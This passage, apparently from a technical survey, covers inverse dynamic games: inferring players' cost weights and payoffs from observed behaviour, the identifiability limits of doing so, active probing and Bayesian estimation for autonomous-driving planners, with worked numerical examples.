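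The set of costs that fit can also be empty. A player who always pushes the table away from its mark isn't minimizing any positive cost on distance. Huang and colleagues extend Kalman's 1964 test from one controller to several players. When only the costs on the state are free, their test uses just the dynamics and the strategies to check whether any such costs would make those strategies an equilibrium. One condition is that, given the others' strategies, each player's feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency. In their example with three states and two players, the first player's strategy meets this condition but fails a second one, so no costs on the state can explain it. An empty set is evidence that the estimated gains are wrong or that the players aren't in equilibrium.

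Günther and colleagues object to one step in the derivation by Inga and colleagues, which inverts a matrix that generally has no inverse. The resulting equations are still correct, and Günther and colleagues derive them by multiplying by the matrix instead of inverting it. The game without noise is a special case of the game they study.

### Solution sets for nonlinear games

In nonlinear games, a few gains no longer describe a strategy, but the same two-stage approach works if the observer knows the right features. Karg, Varga and Hohmann (*Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, 2024) first fit each player's feedback strategy to the recordings. They assume that each player's remaining cost, as a function of the state, is a weighted sum of known functions. They then substitute the fitted strategies into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which generalize the Riccati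 equations to nonlinear games. After this substitution, the equations are linear in each player's weights, and the observer can evaluate them at any state, including states that never occurred in the recordings.

Their excitation condition requires only that more data points wouldn't raise the rank, whereas the one in Molloy and colleagues requires full rank. Any freedom that remains once their condition is met comes from the game itself, not from a shortage of data.

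In their example, two players influence a system with two state variables, and the first obeys

dx1/dt = −2x1 + x2.

The first player's true cost on the state is 2x1² + 2x2². The method returned 1.004x1² + 0.498x1x2 + 2x2², which produced trajectories nearly identical to the true ones. This is the same harmless ambiguity as in the point-mass game, though less obvious. The two costs differ by 0.498(2x1² − x1x2), and 2x1² − x1x2 equals −x1 times the rate of change of x1. Over the whole game, that expression therefore adds up to half the squared starting value of x1, whatever the players do.

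The weight on x1² can be anything from about 0.11 to nearly 36 if the only other requirement is that the cost on the state be positive everywhere except at the origin. Its true value is 2, so a researcher who reported only the estimate of 1.004 would describe the behavior correctly but underestimate the weight by about half.

A solution set can be wrong if the assumed cost features are wrong. When Karg and colleagues added an error of x1⁴/5 to the first player's assumed cost, the estimated weight on x1² became −3.6, and the predicted trajectories didn't even show the right trends. The test was severe because they evaluated the equations at states as large as 10, where the error is ten times the true cost on x1. Still, they found no general bound on the prediction error that a wrong cost feature can cause, whereas errors in fitting the strategies had a bounded effect.

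### Rewards without features

The ambiguity is largest when the observer assumes no features. Researchers in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning often use finite sets of states and actions and treat the reward for each combination as a separate unknown. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Freihaut and Ramponi, studies the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the observed strategies are an equilibrium.

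A single encounter at a crossing shows how large such a set can be. Two drivers each choose to go or to wait, and an observer sees the first go and the second wait. Each driver has four possible rewards, one for each combination of choices. Equilibrium places just one condition on each driver:

R1(go, wait) ≥ R1(wait, wait)

R2(go, wait) ≥ R2(go, go)

Each pair lists the first driver's choice first. The conditions don't constrain what the first driver would prefer if the second also went, so some feasible rewards describe a driver who would brake and others describe one who would rather crash. A robot deciding whether to go needs to know which kind of driver it faces.

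The feasible set always includes the trivial solution of zero rewards for everything, as *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* notes. Continuous actions narrow the set, because a smooth optimum gives an equation instead of an inequality. Features narrow it much further by linking the costs of situations that occurred to the costs of those that didn't. If a driver's distance from others enters the cost through a single weight, a near miss on Monday constrains predictions of the driver's behavior on Tuesday. This is a large part of why cost features are so useful, but it also means that wrong features can be very misleading.

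### What regularization adds

When several weights fit equally well, a common remedy is L2 regularization, which adds a small penalty on large weights, such as ε(q1² + q2²), to the fitting error. Li and colleagues plot the error for their two-push game and show that the penalty reduces the number of best solutions. Of the two candidates, the penalty favors (1, 1), whose sum of squares is 2, over (0.5, 2), whose sum of squares is 4.25.

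The penalty selects (1, 1), which is correct in their example only by luck. If the true weights were (0.5, 2), the recorded path would be identical and the penalty would still select (1, 1). The choice also depends on the normalization. If an observer fixes both effort weights at 1, the candidates are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have the same sum of squares, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. On the line left by the one-push game, the same observer would get 0.75 for both players, a third answer that also fits perfectly.

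The penalty can even make a correct estimate wrong. On the noise-free path of the two-push game, with fit measured by the squared errors in the two positions, setting ε to just 0.0001 moves the best weights from the true (1, 1) to about (1.18, 0.56). The predicted positions change by only about 0.002, but the second player's estimated weight falls to little more than half its true value. The path contains so little information about the difference between the players that even a tiny penalty outweighs it.

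An observer may be regularizing without realizing it, because when a matrix is singular, many least-squares routines return the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, often without a warning. The formulas in Molloy and colleagues and in Karg and colleagues make this choice explicit by including an arbitrary vector. Setting the vector to zero gives the smallest solution, and varying it gives the others.

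Regularization has legitimate uses. It keeps solvers stable. Li and colleagues, for example, added a small penalty so that the open-loop method would work on their three-car game. It also makes results reproducible and stops estimates from drifting between updates among weights that fit equally well. If earlier measurements of many drivers suggest typical weights, penalizing deviations from those weights is a reasonable way to use that knowledge. The evidence then comes from the other drivers, so it is useful only to the extent that they resemble this one.

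The observer can check how much of an estimate comes from the penalty by refitting the weights with the penalty centered on a different point, such as (0.5, 2) instead of zero. Weights that the data determine will hardly change, but in the two-push game the estimate would jump to the other solution.

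## Collecting data that separates the candidates

An observer left with several candidate sets of weights needs a recording of a situation in which the candidates predict different behavior. More recordings of the same kind only reduce noise. In the one-push table game, for example, no starting point separates the ratios 1 and 0.5 from the swapped ratios if the observer sees only the table.

One trial without player 2 is enough. If player 2 is inactive, and both the observer and player 1 know it, the table stops at

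x2 = x1/(1 + q1/r1).

With r1 = 1 and x1 = 1, this value is 0.5 if q1 = 1 and 0.667 if q1 = 0.5. Player 1 needs to know that no help is coming. If it still expected help, it would push less and the observer would underestimate q1, just as when modeling player 1 alone.

Smaller changes also work in principle. Suppose player 2 stands on a slippery floor, so that only a fraction c of the push reaches the table, and everyone knows c. The table then stops at x1/(1 + q1/r1 + c² q2/r2), and any c below 1 separates the candidates:

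| Fraction c | Ratios 1 and 0.5 | Ratios 0.5 and 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 0.4016 | 0.4032 | 0.0016 |

Averaging n readings reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so the last trial needs roughly a hundred times as many readings as the one above it.

### Payoffs offset by the future

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out which changes an observer needs to identify payoffs when the game has finitely many states and actions. Their main example is a firm that decides each quarter whether to serve a market. There are M states, the firm has A actions, and its rivals have B combinations of actions. The firm receives a payoff u(x, a, b), the opposite of a cost, and discounts the future by a known factor δ. Small private shocks make its choices partly random. The observer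 knows how these shocks are distributed, and so can infer from the frequency of each choice how much more one action is worth to the firm than another.

The worth of action a in state x is

v(x, a) = Σb q(b | x) [ u(x, a, b) + δ Σx′ P(x′ | x, a, b) V(x′) ],

where q is the rivals' policy, P describes the dynamics and V(x′) is the value of being in state x′ from then on. The payoff u never appears alone in this formula. The firm's behavior reflects its sum with future values, averaged over what the rivals do, and each of these operations can hide part of the payoff.

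Future values can hide a player's payoffs from an observer. For example, suppose a player can freely choose the next of two states, and δ is 0.9. With no payoffs, the player is indifferent between all actions. The player remains indifferent if we add a payoff of 10 for leaving state 1, 1 for staying there, −9 for entering it and 0 for staying out. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as leaving at once. Entering gives −9 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in discounted future value, for a total of 0, the same as staying out. The observer therefore can't detect the added payoffs.

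The same trick works in any game. Choose any number h(x) for each state and add

h(x) − δ Σx′ P(x′ | x, a, b) h(x′)

to the payoff. Every action in state x is then worth exactly h(x) more, and the differences between actions stay the same. The product of position and velocity in the point-mass game was hard to detect for a similar reason.

If the payoffs are unrestricted, changing the dynamics helps separate the candidates, but changing the rivals' behavior doesn't, because the added term compensates for every combination of actions separately. Suppose attempts to stay in state 1 start to fail half the time. For the player with the added payoffs, trying to stay is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and leaving is still worth 10, so this player will usually leave, while the player with no payoffs is still indifferent.

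### Payoffs averaged over a rival's actions

New dynamics can't expose everything either. Suppose a player receives these extra payoffs, whatever the player's own action:

| | Rival waits | Rival goes |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1 | 4 |
| State 2 | −6 | 4 |

The observer has watched the rival follow two policies. Under the first, the rival goes with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and the extra payoff averages 0 in both states. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, and the extra payoff averages 1 in both states. Because the average under each policy is the same in both states, the extra payoff gives the player no reason to prefer one action to another, however the actions move the state.

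A third policy can break this pattern. If the rival goes half the time in both states, the extra payoff averages 1.5 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and the player will try to be in state 1. But a third policy in which the rival goes with probability 0.6 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2 would not help, because the extra payoff would average 2 in both states.

Liu and Lin use this construction to count the policies an observer needs. A hidden payoff of this kind consists of MB numbers, and each of the E observed policies adds one unknown, its constant average. Each policy's average must be the same in all M states, which gives ME equations and leaves at least MB − (M − 1)E directions free. One of these is harmless, since adding the same constant to every payoff never changes behavior. The observer needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) policies to eliminate the others.

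If the payoff depends on the rivals' actions only through K known features, one of which may be a constant, K replaces B. The number of policies needed is then

(MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up.

Liu and Lin prove that this many well-chosen policies, combined with two sets of dynamics, always suffice.

For M = K = 2 the formula gives 3. If the player and the single rival each have two actions and the payoffs are unrestricted, there are eight unknown payoffs, and the observer can learn at most seven after fixing the harmless constant. Each combination of a policy and a set of dynamics supplies two equations. Three policies under one set of dynamics give six independent equations, which leave undetermined the constant and one change in the payoffs that future values can offset. Repeating the three policies under a second set of dynamics adds a seventh independent equation.

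Restricting the payoffs reduces the number of policies enormously when there are many rivals. With ten rivals that are each either in or out of a market, and at least as many states as features, the counts are:

| What the payoff may depend on | Features K | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|
| The number of active rivals, linearly | 2 | 3 |
| A separate effect for each rival | 11 | 12 |
| Every combination of rivals | 1,024 | 1,025 |

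When K is smaller than B, a single set of dynamics can also be enough, because the offsetting payoffs usually have to vary with the rivals' actions in ways that the features don't allow. But the observer may then need more policies. When M = A = K = 2, for example, the observer needs at least four, because each policy supplies only two of the seven equations required.

All of this assumes that the player's payoffs stay the same while the rivals or the dynamics change. It also concerns discrete choices, so the counts don't carry over directly to cars moving continuously.

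### Identifiable but poorly measured

Policies can be arbitrarily close together and still provide the required number of independent equations. Liu and Lin moved the three rival policies in their two-state example closer together. The number of independent equations stayed at seven, but the smallest singular value shrank in proportion to the distance between the policies.

They prove a general limit. Let η be the largest distance between an observed rival policy and a common baseline, and let d be the largest number of rivals whose actions interact in the payoff. If the payoff is identifiable at all, the smallest singular value is at most

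C η^d,

where C doesn't depend on how many policies or sets of dynamics the observer collects. The exponent comes from the private shocks, which are independent across rivals. An effect that occurs only when two particular rivals act together becomes visible only if both change their behavior, and its size depends on the product of the two changes. If each rival's probability of acting moves by 0.1, the visible effect is on the order of 0.01.

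The variance of the estimate in the weakest direction is at least proportional to 1/(n η^(2d)), where n is the number of independent observations and η measures how much the policies differ. If the policies differ by a tenth as much, estimating the separate effects of individual rivals (d = 1) requires about a hundred times as much data, and estimating the effects of pairs of rivals (d = 2) requires about ten thousand times as much.

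Too little variation in a rival's behavior can leave payoffs poorly estimated. Liu and Lin examined American Airlines' decisions to serve routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. Their data covered 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. The rival, Southwest, was active in 95.4 percent of these combinations, so its behavior varied little. They divided the data by period and route length to obtain six policies. The resulting equations had rank 42 for 48 unknowns, so the data identified some payoff directions that involve Southwest. But even the most precisely estimated of these had a 95 percent interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behavior spanned only 8.9 units. Shrinking the interval to that span would take roughly 35 times as much information.

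Even these figures are probably optimistic. Liu and Lin tried five ways of defining the states and dividing the data, and under three of them Southwest's policies differed between the groups by no more than sampling noise would produce. The groups also contained different mixes of routes. If Southwest treats two types of route differently, its average behavior will differ between the groups even though its policy on each type is the same in both groups, and such differences provide no information about American's payoffs. Liu and Lin therefore present the exercise as a check on the data and not as an estimate of how Southwest affects American.

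A robot that records traffic at one intersection may face a similar problem if most drivers there yield in much the same way. Before fitting any weights, it can check how much the drivers' behavior varies.

The usual error bars can also mislead because they leave out the error in the estimated dynamics and rival policies. In simulations with two rivals and 8,000 markets, conventional 95 percent intervals for rival effects contained the true value only 75 to 78 percent of the time. A method that includes these errors achieved 95 percent coverage for all the payoffs jointly, but only 73 percent with 500 markets.

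### Watching an agent in different groups

Changing an agent's companions can separate what it wants for itself from what it wants for others. Suppose player 1 counts a fraction α of player 2's cost as their own. They can't change player 2's effort cost, so their optimality condition becomes

r1 u1 + (q1 + α q2) x2 = 0.

With r1 = q2 = 1, player 1 behaves identically whether it is selfish with q1 = 1 or partly altruistic with q1 = α = 0.5. The two candidates behave differently if player 2 is replaced by a selfish partner who puts a weight of 3 on the mark and 2 on effort. A selfish player 1 then pushes by 0.29 and an altruistic one by 0.44, because the altruist works harder when its partner cares more about the mark.

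Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea for games with finitely many states. Agent i, in a group of n, acts on the reward

Ri = ri + αi/(n − 1) × (the sum of the other agents' ri),

where ri depends only on the state and agent i's own action. An αi of 1 means that the agent values the others' average welfare as much as its own, and a negative αi means that it wants to harm them.

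They prove that observing every agent in two groups can determine each αi exactly and each ri up to a constant, if the two groups make the agent's actions lead to sufficiently different futures. Let Ta be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action a and the others follow their policies. Each group has a stack containing the matrices I − δTa for all actions, one on top of another. The matrix formed by putting the two stacks side by side must have rank 2M − 1. Then the only offset by future values that works in both groups is a constant.

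This is consistent with Liu and Lin, even though the physical dynamics never change. Their result requires a second set of dynamics only when payoffs are unrestricted, and in this model an agent's own reward cannot depend on what the others do.

The number of groups can be small. Three people who work in pairs form three pairs, and each person belongs to two. In simulated games with three players at a time from a pool of four, Villin and Dimitrakakis gave their main method the same total data from either one group or all four. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, using all four groups reduced the error in estimated altruism from 0.35 to 0.02. The error in the estimates of the agents' own rewards fell by a factor of seven. A slower method, which assumes the same kind of equilibrium that generated the data, improved much less, from 0.06 to 0.04.

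They also simulated a kitchen where two of three slightly antisocial chefs work each shift. Using estimates from all three pairs, they built an artificial partner that could act with any chosen degree of altruism. Its effect on the remaining chef was close to that of a partner who knew the true rewards. When they used estimates from only one pair, the error in this effect was 13 times as large.

Splitting a fixed amount of data among more groups leaves less for each, and an observer on a road can't assign drivers to groups. The method also assumes that agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic toward everyone. Friends may roughly know one another's rewards, but strangers at an intersection don't, and few people are equally altruistic toward everyone.

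### Choosing an informative action

A robot that takes part in the game can create the variation itself. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, derive a general rule for choosing such actions. The robot plans actions that maximize the sum over time of

h(next observation | past observations and actions) − h(next observation | current observation, action and belief).

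Here h is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the belief is the robot's estimate of the unknown parameters. The difference is the uncertainty about the next observation that comes from not knowing the parameters. If the two candidates for the table game are equally likely, the ordinary game scores zero because both predict 0.4. The trial without player 2 scores up to one bit because the candidates predict 0.5 and 0.667. The rule covers learning about other agents, but it assumes the robot's actions don't change the parameters it is trying to learn.

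Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, use a more specific rule. In a Stackelberg game, a leader acts first and a follower sees the action before responding. They assume that the follower chooses response uF with a probability proportional to exp(−β JF), where JF is the follower's cost and β is a known number that says how consistently the follower chooses cheap actions. After each round, the leader re-estimates the unknown parameters θ by maximum likelihood. It then computes, for each action uL it could take next, the Fisher information

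F(uL) = E[ ∇ log p(uF | uL, θ) ∇ log p(uF | uL, θ)ᵀ ],

where the gradient is with respect to θ. This matrix measures how strongly the follower's likely response depends on the parameters. The leader picks the action that maximizes its trace, its determinant or its smallest eigenvalue. The last choice targets the weakest direction. The trace can be large even if one direction remains entirely unmeasured.

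In the table game, let player 1 lead and leave the table at s, and suppose that only q2 is unknown. The follower's push then has mean −q2 s/(q2 + 2) and variance 1/(β(q2 + 2)), and the Fisher information is

4β s²/(q2 + 2)³ + 1/(2(q2 + 2)²).

The information that a response gives about q2 grows with the square of s, so the leader learns most by pushing the table away from the mark. With q2 = 1 and β = 100, one response determines q2 to within about 0.26 if the leader leaves the table at 1, and about 0.13 if the leader moves it to 2. But moving the table farther away also makes the job harder for both players. In traffic, a similar probe might be cutting in front of another driver to see whether they brake.

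Chen and colleagues therefore add a version in which the leader minimizes

its expected cost − ρt × the information,

where the factor ρt falls to zero over time. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth under both rules. For quadratic costs, the cost-conscious leader's actions also converge to what a fully informed leader would do. In simulations with three unknown parameters, the informative actions gave less variable estimates after 20 rounds than random actions did. The cost-conscious leader also approached the equilibrium sooner than one who never explored, although the two ended up about equally close. There is no guarantee for a finite number of rounds, and the proofs assume that every possible action already distinguishes any two values of the parameters. They therefore don't show that probing can resolve an ambiguity like the one in the table game.

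The model also assumes that the follower responds honestly to every probe, which a strategic follower might not do. Suppose player 2 has q2 = 1 but never pushes, and the leader concludes that q2 = 0. The leader's best push is then 0.5, compared with 0.31 if it knew that q2 = 1. Player 2's cost falls from 0.160 to 0.125, even though the table stops slightly farther from the mark. Until the leader is convinced, player 2's cost is 0.240 instead of the 0.160 it would get by responding honestly, but in a long interaction the later reduction outweighs this increase.

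### Paying agents until they are indifferent

Payments can reveal an agent's utilities by showing how much it takes to change the agent's choice. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal, an outside party that watches agents play a repeated game and can pay them for particular actions. With one agent, the principal starts with equal payments for all actions. After each round, it subtracts a small multiple of the agent's observed strategy from the payments and adjusts them to keep their sum fixed. This makes the action the agent just chose less attractive and the others more attractive.

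If going is worth 0.6 to a driver and waiting is worth 0.2, the driver goes when both actions pay 1, so the payment for going falls and the payment for waiting rises. At payments of 0.8 and 1.2, both actions are worth 1.4 in total and the driver is indifferent. The difference in payments, 0.4, equals the difference in utilities. In general, the negative of the average payment converges to the agent's utility, up to a constant.

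A quicker search for the tipping point can fail because agents that learn from experience respond to past payments as well as current ones. An agent that earned a lot from one action may stick with it long after the payment has changed. Averaging over many rounds solves this problem for a single agent if the agent's average regret shrinks toward zero. With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and pays the others to follow its recommendations. It also sends each agent separate signals so that what the agent learned in one phase doesn't carry over to the next.

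Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers all the utilities to within ε, apart from terms that an agent's own action can't affect. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in the number of action combinations, which grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. Total payments grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and no method can avoid this in general.

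The principal also has to make every combination of actions occur. In the earlier example of two drivers at a crossing, the observer couldn't tell whether the first driver would brake if the second also went. To find out, the principal would have to pay the second driver to go while the first decides, which risks a crash. The method suits online markets or simulations better than roads.

An agent can deceive by acting as if its utilities were slightly different, but this increases its regret, so the difference between its real and pretended utilities has to shrink as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee does not cover an agent willing to accept lasting regret now for a better outcome later.

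### When the rival knows about the search

*Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games* (Palafox, Milzman and colleagues, 2024) models a rival who knows what the other player is trying to learn. A defender guards a tower against an attacker who has a stronger force in one of three directions. The defender doesn't know which one, and divides a fixed number of scouts among the three. If the attacker favors direction i, the scouts discover this with probability ri, the share of scouts sent there, and they never raise a false alarm. The attacker sees the allocation and the scouts' report before the two sides deploy their forces.

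To choose the allocation, the defender solves the game for every possible report and computes how the expected cost changes with each share, including through shifts in both sides' equilibrium strategies. It then moves the shares in the direction that lowers this cost, rescales them to add up to 1, and repeats.

When all three directions were equally likely, the best allocation sent every scout in one direction. Any allocation then gives the same one-in-three chance of an alarm, but the absence of an alarm rules out the north if all the scouts are watching it, and leaves all three directions equally likely if the scouts are spread evenly. The gain was small, however. Palafox and colleagues found that the expected cost was nearly the same for every allocation because changes in its separate terms largely canceled out. If using scouts added to the cost, a defender might do better without them.

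In this example, the attacker's advantage in its favored direction was so large that it attacked there even when the defender had detected the plan and moved all its forces to meet it. With a smaller advantage, the attacker might switch direction after an alarm, which would make the scouts' report less useful. Even then, the attacker couldn't mislead the scouts, because their report depends only on its true preference. A driver can also change the evidence, because a robot has to infer the driver's preferences from the driving itself.

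## Estimating and planning while the interaction runs

A robot in traffic has to act before it has a complete recording, so most planners repeatedly observe, update the estimated objectives, solve the game and act. The merging planner from Liu and colleagues works this way and keeps a single best estimate for each driver.

In the first few seconds of an interaction, almost any estimate fits the observations, so the best-fitting one may be wrong. In the intersection example from Jain and colleagues, nearly every goal fits the oncoming car's motion equally well while it is still approaching, and an optimizer returns a more or less arbitrary one. In one run it returned "straight ahead", and the robot set off quickly across the intersection. The estimate changed to the correct goal once the other car began to turn left, but by then the robot could no longer avoid a collision.

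### From a best guess to probabilities

A robot can avoid this overconfidence by keeping a probability for each possible set of weights w. When it receives an observation y, it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | y) ∝ p(y | w) p(w)

The prior p(w) describes what the robot believed before the observation, and the posterior p(w | y) what it should believe afterward.

Let player 2 in the one-push table game be a robot that knows everything except q1. It gives even odds to q1 = 1, which predicts u1 = −0.4, and q1 = 0.5, which predicts u1 = −0.25. It then measures a push of −0.35 with a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Up to a common factor, the likelihoods are

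q1 = 1: exp(−0.05²/(2 × 0.1²)) = 0.88

q1 = 0.5: exp(−0.10²/(2 × 0.1²)) = 0.61

so the probability of q1 = 1 is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.61), or about 59 percent. A planner that keeps only the best estimate would treat q1 = 1 as certain, although it has a 41 percent chance of being wrong. Allowing other values of q1 doesn't help much. The best fit is then 0.81, but a reading one standard deviation weaker or stronger would have given 0.5 or 1.23.

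If q1 is 1, each further independent reading typically multiplies the odds in favor of that value by about three, so three readings raise its probability to about 97 percent. The readings shift the odds because the candidates predict different pushes. When the candidates predict the same thing, as with a car that is still approaching an intersection, more readings don't change the odds.

The prior matters a lot in that situation. If only one in ten of the players the robot had met before had q1 = 1, the same push of −0.35 would leave the probability of q1 = 1 at just 14 percent.

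### Particle filters

The update is trivial with two candidates, but nobody can compute the posterior exactly when each driver has several continuous weights. The approximations differ mainly in how many games they must solve while the robot is moving.

A particle filter keeps a list of guesses, called particles, each with its own probability. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) uses one to infer which of several equilibria people are playing when their costs are known. For example, two people whose paths cross may pass in either order with the same costs. For three agents crossing the same space, the paper reports eight distinct equilibria. In two of them, all the agents circle the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and the other six are the possible orders of passing.

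Their robot solves the game from 50 random sets of starting strategies and treats each solution as a particle. At every time step, it solves the game again for each particle from the latest state, starting from that particle's previous solution. It multiplies each particle's probability by the likelihood of the observed movement, merges particles that have reached the same equilibrium, and acts on the most probable one. In 100 simulated runs with three agents, all three had lower costs than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random.

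Solving one three-agent game took about 50 milliseconds from scratch but just under 2 milliseconds with a good starting guess, so 50 particles fit into the 0.1-second time step. With five agents, the robot used 150 particles at 131 milliseconds each, so a full update took 19.7 seconds on a single processor thread. Merging reduced the average to 3.2 seconds, which is still far too slow for traffic, although the games can run in parallel.

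Peters and colleagues left unknown costs to future work. The same procedure applies if each particle includes a guess at the weights, but it needs many more particles. Trying every combination of ten values for each of three weights requires solving 1,000 games for one other car.

The particles also have to include a value close to the true one. If the robot considers only q1 = 1 and q1 = 0.5 but the true value is 2, player 1 will push by 0.57, and an accurate reading of that push will raise the probability of q1 = 1, half the true value, to 98 percent.

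### The unscented Kalman filter

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, need to solve far fewer games because they assume that the posterior is Gaussian. Their unscented Kalman filter describes n unknowns by a mean and a covariance. It places 2n + 1 guesses, called sigma points, at the mean and on either side of it. It then solves a game for each guess and compares the predicted next states with the observed one.

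For one unknown with mean μ and variance Σ, let ŷ be the average prediction, P the variance of the predictions plus that of the noise, and S the covariance between the guesses and their predictions. The update is

K = S/P, new mean = μ + K(y − ŷ), new variance = Σ − K²P.

Suppose the robot in the table game starts with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for q1. With a suitable spread, the central point has zero weight and the other two points are 0.5 and 1, the same candidates as before. Then ŷ = −0.325, P = 0.075² + 0.1² = 0.0156, S = −0.0188 and K = −1.2. The reading of −0.35 moves the mean to 0.78 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.2.

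A single Gaussian is a reasonable summary if players vary continuously. If there are only two kinds of player, a q1 of 0.78 describes neither. The problem is worse for the oncoming car, since the average of "straight" and "left" is a goal no driver has. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians, which would need more games.

Their filter estimates three numbers for each other driver: a desired speed, a desired lane, and the weight on staying away from other cars. It also assumes that these numbers drift slightly over time, which stops the filter from becoming so confident that it ignores a change. In a simulated highway merge, the filter and planner together took the following times on a 16-core processor:

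| Cars | Sigma points | Average time per update | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.6 ms | 132 |
| 3 | 13 | 26.3 ms | 38 |
| 4 | 19 | 87.3 ms | 11 |

The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so some updates took much longer, which is a problem for a planner with a deadline. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that the robot could update its plan frequently and its estimates less often.

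Over 50 simulations, the typical error in its three-second predictions began at around 4 meters and fell within about a second to nearly that of a planner that knew the true objectives. After 12 seconds, the error in the desired speed had shrunk by a factor of 100 and the error in the desired lane by a factor of 20, but the error in the weight on closeness had only halved, because that weight has no effect on the cars' motion when they are far apart. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the weight becomes measurable as soon as it matters. That is true for prediction at a distance, but the robot still enters a close encounter with a poor estimate of the weight it most needs there.

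### Learning the distribution in advance

Jain and colleagues move most of the computation to before the drive. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them, and build a game solver into the reconstruction. In their intersection experiments, the unknown is the other driver's goal position, and the cost weights are fixed. During training, the system repeats four steps:

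1. The first network, the encoder, takes the last 15 positions and headings and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a vector z of 16 numbers, which have no physical meaning.
2. The second network, the decoder, turns a random draw of z into a goal position.
3. The game solver computes the equilibrium trajectories for that goal.
4. The system compares these trajectories with the observed ones and adjusts both networks to improve the match.

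Step 4 requires derivatives of the equilibrium with respect to the goal, which come from the implicit function theorem. The training objective for an observation y is to maximize

E[log p(y | z)] − D(q(z | y) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, p(z) is a standard Gaussian, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's output close to the standard Gaussian unless the observation justifies a departure. Although z is Gaussian, the decoder can bend it into a distribution of goals with several peaks.

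Training the networks doesn't require labels for the drivers' goals. The decoder affects the reconstruction only through the solver, which treats the decoder's output as a goal, so the decoder has to learn to produce goals that explain the trajectories. Training also yields a prior, because decoding random draws from the standard Gaussian gives the distribution of goals across the dataset. However, the method can't recover information missing from the data. For example, a network trained only on the table's final positions in the one-push game would never learn which player cares more.

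Training on 560 simulated interactions took about 14 hours. On the road, the robot needs only the first two steps to estimate the other driver's goal, and they produce 1,000 samples of it in about 7 milliseconds without solving a game. The robot still has to solve a game to plan its own motion.

In a simpler highway test, one car follows another in a single lane, and the network estimates the rear driver's desired speed. When the front car is faster, the rear driver travels at that desired speed, and the posterior has one sharp peak. When the front car is in the way, the data are uninformative, and the posterior is broad with two peaks, close to the prior. The network learned those peaks from other drivers in the training data who had a clear road.

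### Comparison with point estimates

In the main test, Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations of the intersection with randomly chosen starting positions for the robot. They counted a run as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal. These are the rates when the other car turned left:

| What the robot plans with | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
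|---|---|---|
| Posterior, lowest expected cost | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Posterior, most probable goal only | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Best-fitting goal, search from a random start | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Best-fitting goal, search from a draw from the prior | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Random draw from the prior, no estimation | 17.8% | 7.6% |

When the other car arrived first, fitting its goal to the observations alone was barely better than drawing a goal at random from the prior. Most of the improvement came from combining the prior with the observations, since even a robot that planned with only the most probable goal had very few collisions. Planning with the full distribution removed the rest, but the reported percentages fit a group of 129 runs, in which 0.8 percent would be a single run. There is stronger evidence for using the full distribution when the robot arrived first, because planning with one goal then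 also led to standoffs in which both cars entered the intersection and had to brake.

The tests favor the Bayesian method because their drivers came from the same distribution as those in the training data, with half turning left and half going straight. Where left turns are much rarer or more common, the learned prior would be wrong, and the robot would rely on it most early in the interaction, when it has few observations. The test drivers were also simulated and computed their actions from the same kind of game.

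Jain and colleagues then added a camera image, which can help before a car's motion indicates what it will do. A pretrained vision network reduces the image to 768 numbers, which the encoder uses together with the trajectory. In one experiment, 80 percent of the other vehicles were cars and the rest were trucks. Half of the cars turned left, and none of the trucks did. Without the image, the probability of a left turn starts at 40 percent. Seeing a car raises it to 50 percent, and seeing a truck lowers it to zero. With images, the robot stopped steering out of the way of trucks that were going straight. Collisions with left-turning cars fell from 1.7 to 0.6 percent, a difference of only a few runs.

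### Planning with several possibilities

Suppose the robot in the table game has reached 59 percent for q1 = 1, and that two pushes are still to come, with open-loop play. It will learn the true value of q1 after the first. It could commit to the likelier value, minimize its expected cost with one fixed sequence, prepare for the worst case, or make its second push depend on what it learns:

| Plan | First push | Second push if q1 = 1 | Second push if q1 = 0.5 |
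|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to q1 = 1 | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Average | 0.258 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Worst case | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Branching | 0.258 | 0.062 | 0.106 |

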